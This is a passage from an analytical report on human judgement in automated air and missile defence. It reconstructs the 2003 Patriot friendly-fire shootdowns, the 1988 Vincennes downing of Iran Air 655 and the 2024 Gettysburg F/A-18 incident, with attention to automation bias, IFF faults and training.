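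The formula also assumes that the operator is alert, although the crew may have been waiting for hours. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun against a missile the Houthis had fired from Yemen. According to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, no American warship had needed the gun before in that campaign, because other weapons had stopped the missiles and drones further out. An operator in that position might need four seconds to notice and understand an alarm. That delay matters little when there are 38 seconds to decide, but it uses up most of a 5-second window.

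Finally, T covers a single decision and doesn't show how many attacks can follow from it. In automatic mode, Phalanx engages one threat after another without human input until it runs out of ammunition. Later versions hold 1,550 rounds and fire up to 4,500 a minute, so they can shoot for about 21 seconds in total before reloading. Those 21 seconds could cover several engagements, spread over a few minutes or a whole day.

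### Deciding before activation

When an operator will have only a few seconds to decide, people have to make most of the important decisions before they switch the system on. The crew of MANTIS, a German gun system for protecting bases, first assess what is in the air and decide whether to activate it. After that it works without them, although they can shut it down quickly. The choice of ammunition is another decision made in advance. For C-RAM, the US Army chose rounds that destroy themselves in flight, so that live ones don't land on friendly areas. The naval Phalanx fires solid metal projectiles that don't destroy themselves.

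Decisions made before an attack can replace a decision during it if the sensors can reliably tell threats from everything else. This is fairly easy with mortar shells, since little else in the sky moves like one. It is harder with aircraft, because speed limits wide enough to include slow anti-ship missiles might also include a jet like the A-6, and Phalanx has no IFF to tell them apart. A commander who wants to use automatic mode safely therefore needs some other way to keep friendly and civilian aircraft away from the ship.

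The situation also has to stay roughly as the commander expected. Someone who switches on an automatic system for ten minutes during an attack can predict fairly well what will be in the sky. Over a whole day, a damaged friendly aircraft might come home early by an unplanned route. Limiting the time in automatic mode reduces this risk, but only if the crew know when an attack is likely.

The main concern with vehicle protection systems is harm to people nearby. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the United States had not fielded one by 2017, partly because many of these systems use explosive rounds that could hurt civilians or friendly troops. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from limited use in combat. A tank commander can turn the system off before soldiers on foot come close. But if a soldier runs past while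 it is on, nobody can stop an individual shot, so the commander must either accept that danger or leave the tank without this protection.

Earlier decisions can't replace later ones when the right choice depends on an event after activation that the sensors can't detect, such as a ceasefire or an airliner leaving its planned route. A person who learns of the event has to be able to intervene in time. Someone also has to check that earlier precautions are in place. After the *Yugiri* accident, Japanese officials thought the gun's programming should have protected the aircraft, but under manual control the aircraft's safety depended on when the gunnery officer gave the order to fire.

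## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 by mistake, killing three airmen. Both launches followed a human action. The crew that hit the Tornado decided to fire, but the officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18 apparently meant only to get ready.

The full American inquiry reports are secret. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, used them in a study the Army requested in 2004, and he has since published much of what he learned. He had worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and warned in 1992 against relying on its automatic mode. He knows the system unusually well, though he has some interest in showing that his warning was right.

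### Where the automatic mode came from

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two soldiers watch the screens. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the automatic logic came from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. That was a reasonable design for a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept a high risk of error to stop a warhead.

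Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly and enemy aircraft share the sky and a computer is more likely to confuse them. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode also has few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence an engagement while the computer runs it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic as trading control to the computer rather than sharing it.

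When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very pleased with Patriot. Congress's auditors later found, however, that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a 2004 NBC News story.

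After the war, Hawley writes, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misidentified aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that developers never fully fixed this and that the findings didn't reach the training courses. Everyone assumed that operators would make up for the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

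### Thousands of friendly aircraft, nine missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how Patriot performed in Iraq. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot units to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. The Board called this a substantial success.

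Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. The Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft.

Suppose the Patriot's computer had mistaken only one flight in 4,500 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, that would have produced about nine false missiles, as many as the real ones, so a missile symbol on the screen would have been right only half the time. The true error rate may have been much higher. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battalion, refers to hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Crews evidently dismissed nearly all of them, but the Army had taught them to trust the missile symbol, even though it was usually wrong.

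### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to an air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, whose members examined the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

Military aircraft can use several IFF modes at once, including Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Ground crew checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. They thought the power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The aircrew had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but they didn't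 know they needed it.

The Patriot battery could send Mode 4 queries, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry judged that the missing codes made the accident more probable, and so counted them as a contributory factor. Whether they did depends on what had failed on the Tornado, because if its whole transponder had lost power, it wouldn't have answered in Mode 1 either.

As the aircraft started its descent, its flight profile and lack of an identification signal matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many missiles of this type around the world. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

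The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that the computer fired by itself. The crew's query brought no reply, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They launched, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

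The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The difference is important because the crew could have called the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The Ministry's figure is probably better, since it comes from an inquiry into this one accident. Hawley gives his in passing, as an example of how quickly crews have to decide about ballistic missiles, and the computer had not labelled the Tornado as a ballistic missile.

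US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found that the aircraft's IFF had failed, which caused the misidentification, and that the Patriot crew had followed the existing procedures and rules without negligence. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found that the rules were not robust enough. It listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

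The British inquiry didn't rank the factors, but it was more certain about some than others. It stated that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. It judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also found that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting is the most interesting of these for a study of human judgement because it needed no new equipment. But the crew had learned not to wait, and waiting could have killed them if the target had really been a missile.

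### The F/A-18

Scharre describes two precautions the Army added after the loss of the Tornado. Crews had to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles, so the computer could no longer fire at one without their approval. Units also kept their launchers on standby, which let the system track targets but not fire. Hawley says commanders seem to have wanted a second look before any launch.

Against ballistic missiles, however, crews stayed in automatic mode because there was so little time. Firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile now took two human actions, readying the launchers and approving the shot. Firing at a supposed ballistic missile took only the first, because the computer could fire a launcher as soon as it left standby.

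On 2 April, a battery supporting the advance on Baghdad reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which also classified the object as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, reported it too and identified itself as the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

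Hawley and Scharre both write that there was no missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Scharre explains that the batteries' radars may have interfered with one another because the batteries stood in a line along the road to Baghdad, when they would normally have spread out to cover an area. If so, the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have misled both batteries.

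The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired two missiles. They flew to where the radar had placed the target, switched on their seekers, and found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. His IFF was working and Patriot's radar had correctly shown his jet as an aircraft, but neither protected him because the computer had launched the missiles at something else.

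Not everyone agrees that the launch was unintended. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered it. But in Central Command's summary, quoted in the NBC story, the centre orders the battery only "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, in which an operator approves the computer's recommendation to fire without checking it. Lewis had briefed the Defense Science Board's review, so his version deserves some weight. Scharre agrees with Hawley, but he wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars* and may have relied on Hawley. Overall, Hawley's account seems more likely, but it may never be confirmed because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

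Sources also disagree about whether the crews had any warning. Scharre writes that they could not have known the track was false. But Riggs quotes an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs also saw such tracks while with the battalion in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers told Riggs they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. So the soldiers knew that false tracks occurred, but this track looked more credible than the earlier ones because it had a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on the battery and apparent confirmation from other radars.

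Riggs's unnamed Army sources describe a second near miss that night. About 100 miles further south, another battery's screen changed the label on White's lead aircraft, a second F/A-18, from unknown to ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch but waited to look at the flight data, which operators could call up to see whether an object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. The aircraft survived. The battery near Karbala had fired before anyone could look at this data. If the story is accurate, the two incidents are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the case, because the system, the night and the type of error were the same, but the southern crew had more time and used it to check.

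### Hawley's explanation

The study began when Major General Michael Vane, who was in charge of the Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. The study was an expert reconstruction, not an experiment, so it can't show how often a better-trained crew would have made the same mistakes.

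Hawley traces the accidents to the system's design. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army then encouraged a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Its own board of inquiry criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" where crews needed judgement, and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The result was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

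The British investigators, the Army's board and Hawley all found that training was poor, which is strong evidence even though they shared some information. The British board noted that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats but had done little work on false alarms, so it was poorly prepared to judge that an apparent missile wasn't real.

Poor vigilance explains less about the 2003 shootdowns, because neither crew missed an alarm and their main mistake was to believe the alarms they received. The crew that shot down the Tornado reacted within a minute, and Riggs's sources say that the batteries near Karbala were on high alert. Hawley argues that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom needs them, and slow to understand the situation when it suddenly does. This is true in general, and long hours of watching may have left the crews with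 a poorer idea of which friendly aircraft were nearby.

Trust is harder to assess. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have doubted the symbol and still had no good way to check it. Too little trust is also dangerous. According to Riggs, the day after White's death the same battery's radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, in which case the officers were right. But American intelligence had predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads in that area, and if the fifteen missiles had been real, holding fire could have been disastrous.

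Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) say in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that people have "positive human control" when a decision to shoot or not to shoot rests on conscious problem solving rather than on simply following the machine's recommendation. Neither launch in 2003 clearly meets this standard, although a person acted before each one. Hawley later went further and wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. That is too strong as a general rule, because the southern battery's officers had presumably had much the same training and still stopped to check.

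### What the Army changed

After the second accident, the Air Force's first response was to bar Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more of them, so the restriction did no harm. Hawley reported that similar limits still applied in 2017.

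For the longer term, Hawley's team recommended redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and developing crews with much more expertise. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It called for a fix to Mode 4 IFF, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and for better sharing of information between air defence systems. The Army adopted parts of this advice:

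- **Consent to fire.** The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, under which operators have to consent explicitly to an engagement. Hawley describes it in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) as a replacement for the standby arrangement without its drawbacks. It deals directly with the problem in the F/A-18 case, because readying a launcher no longer amounts to permission to fire.
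- **Training.** Courses now include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach crews to question the computer's labels. But in 2017 Hawley found that training was not much longer than before. Units could buy extra training equipment, but the Army had done little to adopt the teaching method that his team thought more important, in which trainees practise hard cases with expert instructors.
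- **Experience.** Hawley found that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews remain young. In June 2025, about 44 soldiers in two Patriot batteries defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar, and the oldest was a 28-year-old captain, according to General Dan Caine in TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*. Age is only a rough guide to skill, of course.

The Army later developed new software to correct many of the faults from 2003, but Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" when a unit tested it. The unit had also prepared badly, so the test couldn't show which errors came from the software and which from the crew. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script.

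The rules for using automatic mode have a gap too. Brookings quotes a later Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. They may engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in either mode and, according to the manual, typically use automatic. But the restriction can't protect an aircraft that the computer has mislabelled as an anti-radiation missile, as happened with the Tornado.

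### The dispute over blame

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It found that, after the launch, there was enough evidence to recognise the mistake and abort the missiles. Hawley thought this unfair and called it an obvious example of hindsight bias, which is judging a past decision by what became clear only afterwards. He thought the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The board's recommendation seems not to have been followed, since Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

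The board's view had some merit, because the speed data was available and the southern battery's officers apparently used it to avoid the same mistake. Central Command's summary also says that soldiers violated the procedures for bringing the launchers to launch status, but it doesn't explain how.

But the director had very little time to abort. White's father told interviewers that the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time, the director would have had to notice the unintended launch, work out that the target was false and get an order to the battery. Few people could do that, so Hawley is probably right about the reprimand.

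One could make a stronger case against the original order, because an officer directing several batteries ought to know what mode they are in. But the safeguard was less than two weeks old, and under it "ready" meant preparation against one type of missile and permission to fire against another. The order was an operator's error, but the confusing procedure made that error easy to make.

### Factors suggested by the two accidents

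Two accidents can't show how much each factor matters, but they suggest what to look for in other cases. The table follows the six steps of a targeting decision, with an extra row for choices made beforehand.

| Step | What happened in 2003 | Factor to check in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before activation | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending jet | Whether anyone adapts the criteria to the local threat and the friendly traffic |
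| Detect | Interference probably created a missile track where there was no missile | Whether crews hear about sensor faults that other units have seen |
| Identify | The Tornado's IFF was silent, and two batteries seemed to confirm a false track | Whether the crew has a second source that can't fail for the same reason |
| Prioritise | Both supposed missiles appeared to be heading for the battery itself | Whether a threat to the crew leads them to skip checks they have time for |
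| Authorise | One crew had learned to fire early, and one officer's order to prepare also released the weapons | Whether crews practise holding fire, and whether permission to fire is a separate act |
| Engage | The missiles' own seekers found a different object from the one on the screen | What else is near the target when the weapon starts searching |
| Abort | White's aircraft had less than ten seconds after he saw the launch | Whether a supervisor can both recognise a mistake and stop it in the time left |

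## Aegis ships that mistook civilian or friendly aircraft in 1988 and 2024

In the Patriot shootdowns, the computer mislabelled an object and soldiers believed it. When the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its computers were tracking the aircraft correctly, but the crew misidentified it. In 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets while some of its identification equipment was failing. Both ships used the Aegis combat system, and both captains decided to fire. The two cases are therefore a test of whether a person's consent is enough to ensure good judgement.

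### What Aegis does and what it leaves to people

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missile launchers. The radar can follow many objects at once. The computers give each object a track number, combine its position with any IFF reply, and share the resulting picture with other ships over a data link. The crew watch this picture in the combat information centre, a room with individual consoles and large shared screens.

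In 1988 crews on Aegis ships did most of the work of identifying aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. Crews could program rules that labelled some objects automatically. One rule on the *Vincennes* labelled objects at very high altitude as an assumed enemy if they flew at 1,150 knots or more, so it did not apply to the airliner, which flew at less than 400 knots. To launch a missile, several people had to press buttons in sequence, and the captain turned a firing key.

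By 2024 the *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class, had more aids for identifying friendly aircraft. Link 16, a data link, carried their positions, and newer IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment could mark them as friendly on the screen. The captain still decided whether to fire, but the crew now also had to know whether all these aids were working.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

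On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments from his superiors. Fogarty had tapes that recorded the ship's radar data and most of the crew's button presses. Nobody had such recordings for the Patriot battalion that shot down the F/A-18.

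The tapes were essential because the crew's memories were wrong. The Pentagon first said that the aircraft was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The captain, Will Rogers, was working under orders that the Navy had loosened after the attack on the *Stark* the year before, so that captains no longer had to wait to be shot at. They still had to identify an aircraft positively before attacking it, unless it showed hostile intent. But local instructions labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" and warned that a suicide attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. Under those instructions, flying like an airliner did little to show that an aircraft was harmless.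 General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, later had the "assumed enemy" instruction corrected.

Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, which had fired at his helicopter. The *Vincennes* opened fire on them four minutes before the airliner took off. At 06:50 one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell around the combat information centre.

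The times below are in GMT and come from Fogarty's report, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | The aircraft, from the ship's recordings | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Leaves Bandar Abbas airport, 47 miles away | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, climbing through about 6,000 feet | An operator announces a possible F-14 fighter |
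| 06:51 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away, at about 11,200 feet | Late in this minute, an operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
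| 06:54:22 | 10 miles away, at about 13,000 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The crew labelled the airliner an F-14 largely because of one IFF reply. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. His equipment didn't follow the selected aircraft automatically, and for almost 90 seconds he left it set to receive replies from the distance of the airport. Signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, so Fogarty thought the operator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis computers recorded only the airliner's civilian code.

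The crew also misread signs that the aircraft was civilian. They had the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The aircraft was about three miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor, which Rogers found suspicious because airliners usually kept to the middle. The large screen in front of his air defence adviser showed the corridor as a single line, which may have made the aircraft look off course.

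The false reports of a descent came from a petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator, whose own console showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously makes new information fit what he already expects. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have read out the falling distance and others may have mistaken it for the altitude. The adviser passed the reports on to Rogers without checking his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the operators. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen, which couldn't show altitude.

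Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Rogers had heard at 06:51 that he faced an F-14 and had still held fire at 20 miles, partly because the aircraft wasn't using its radar. By the time he fired, the aircraft was much closer and he believed it was diving. The evidence can't show how much each of these influenced him, but it would be surprising if the reported descent had made no difference.

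A change of track number is another possible explanation. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS *Sides* labelled it 4131, and the computers correctly merged the two tracks under 4131. A few minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who typed the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft's details.

Fogarty rejected the idea of a mix-up on the data link, because no other aircraft ever carried the number 4131. His reasoning doesn't quite rule out an operator looking up the airliner's old number. One operator did so for five seconds and saw an aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner. The similar speeds may be a coincidence. The tapes couldn't show what Rogers and his two senior officers called up on their consoles, so the question will probably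 stay open.

People took part in this launch at almost every step. Rogers asked his headquarters for approval and got it. But the commander there had no usable live data link and was relying on the *Vincennes*'s own report of an F-14, so his approval was not an independent check on the aircraft's identity.

Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the adviser's seat, leaving an officer who hadn't finished qualifying for the job to coordinate the ship's air defence. The new officer kept pressing buttons in the wrong order, while a colleague asked more than 20 times for permission to assign a guidance radar. Crist thought the rearrangement had left the ship without a second check on its information.

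Rogers's consent was a real decision, since he waited more than a minute past the point at which he had said he would fire. Fogarty gave him credit for waiting. But nobody used the extra time to check the altitude, which would have taken only a glance.

### The unanswered warnings

American ships sent the airliner nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency that airliners weren't expected to answer and four on the civilian one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, thought the airliner's crew either weren't listening to the civilian frequency or didn't realise the four warnings on it were meant for them (UPI, 1988).

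The *Vincennes* had addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says* reports that ICAO's investigators found only one warning specific to Flight 655. The *Sides* sent it about 40 seconds before the end of the flight, although Fogarty's distances suggest just over a minute.

Crowe called the airliner's silence negligent. Fogarty, who was more forgiving and probably fairer, found the standard warnings ambiguous and noted that pilots are very busy just after take-off. The ships could not easily check with air traffic control either, because each had only one radio for civilian frequencies and retuning it could take an hour.

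Silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, but the crew had little experience from which to learn this. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, and only two were airliners.

### Why the Sides held fire

The *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it wasn't using a radar, and he didn't think an F-14 was much of a danger to ships. He also relied on precedent. These reasons would have applied to a fighter as well as to an airliner, so he reached the right decision without having to identify the aircraft first.

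Two men on the *Sides* recalled identifying the aircraft as a routine airline flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing it. Observers also described growing excitement in the ship's combat information centre and shouting about a commercial aircraft. The inquiry's timeline records no message passing these doubts on to the *Vincennes*, which by then had tactical command of the *Sides*.

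The two ships' situations were not closely matched, because the *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards it. If the captain of the *Sides* mistook a hostile aircraft for a harmless one, his ship would be in less danger than Rogers thought his own would be.

### Changes after 1988

Fogarty recommended that the large screens show altitude, and that the IFF equipment automatically follow whichever aircraft an operator selects. He also suggested that crews practise with drones that fly like airliners near simulated enemies. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that a captain didn't have to look back and forth between displays. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any important report that arrived just before firing.

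The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The Navy also started a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied how combat information centre teams work and tested new training and displays.

Nobody was punished, although the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that an officer was faulted for not checking what he told Rogers. Crist had censured one member of the crew, but the US Department of Defense withdrew the censure. Crowe held Iran chiefly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Iran emphasised in its case at the International Court of Justice that the airliner was in Iranian airspace. Fogarty had found that the *Vincennes* entered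 Iranian waters during the fight.

### The Gettysburg and the two F/A-18s

On the night of 21 December 2024, the *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* against the Houthis in the Red Sea. It shot down one F/A-18 returning to the carrier and narrowly missed another. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived.

A year later the Navy released its investigation with many passages blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion between the ships and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members didn't speak up firmly enough to prevent a mistake.

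The *Gettysburg* coordinated air defence for the carrier group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser also took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, so many of its crew didn't know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

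The Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship repeatedly lost Link 16, and that its IFF system showed out-of-date information or failed to match replies with the right aircraft. Crew members didn't properly report these faults to their superiors. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which seems to conflict with its own list of faults.

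The Air Force Times gives the most detailed timeline. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded to the air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders sent more jets to hunt drones and missiles. The *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to object. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed.

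A new watch then took over in the combat information centre. At the same time, a helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch didn't know about the IFF malfunction. The returning jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the watch took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

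The guess had some basis. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official who said the group had shot down two such missiles and two drones. But the investigators found that the crew should have recognized the aircraft as friendly from "multiple data points".

The *Gettysburg* fired one missile at each of two jets between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT. The first jet's crew watched the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

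The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's command post gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Even an order one minute after that report would have been too late for the second jet, but the further delay still mattered because the ship was targeting a third jet and nobody had established what was going wrong.

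Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators thought the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot, though about a minute was very little time to do so. Their finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the whole incident is more convincing, because the faults in IFF and Link 16 had been visible for weeks.

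The investigators criticised Hodges most, finding that he had "low situational awareness" and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

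Hodges left the ship in January 2025. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) quotes the Navy as saying that the departure was on schedule. The Navy has not disclosed any punishments.

Officials told The War Zone that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF fault, and that the work was still under way. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

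### What recurred and what was new

| Factor | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting an attack | Intelligence had warned of one that weekend | The Houthis had attacked that night |
| Misleading identification | A reply from the wrong aircraft | No reliable sign that the jets were friendly |
| Evidence against firing | Correct altitude and civilian code on the consoles | "Multiple data points" |
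| Missed training | Early departure ruled out two exercises for the Gulf | Joint exercise cut by eight days |
| Control from above | Headquarters agreed but couldn't check | Staff saw friendly tracks but gave no order for almost five minutes |
| Data link | Working, apart from a 28-second break | Repeated failures over several weeks |
| Change of watch | Crew at battle stations for over half an hour | New watch shortly before the launch |

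The last two rows were new in 2024, and both concern what the crew knew about their own equipment. A modern ship can recognise friendly aircraft in more ways than the *Vincennes* could. But a crew used to seeing friendly aircraft marked as friendly starts to treat a missing mark as evidence of an enemy. If the crew don't know that IFF is faulty, the better system can mislead them more than having no system would.

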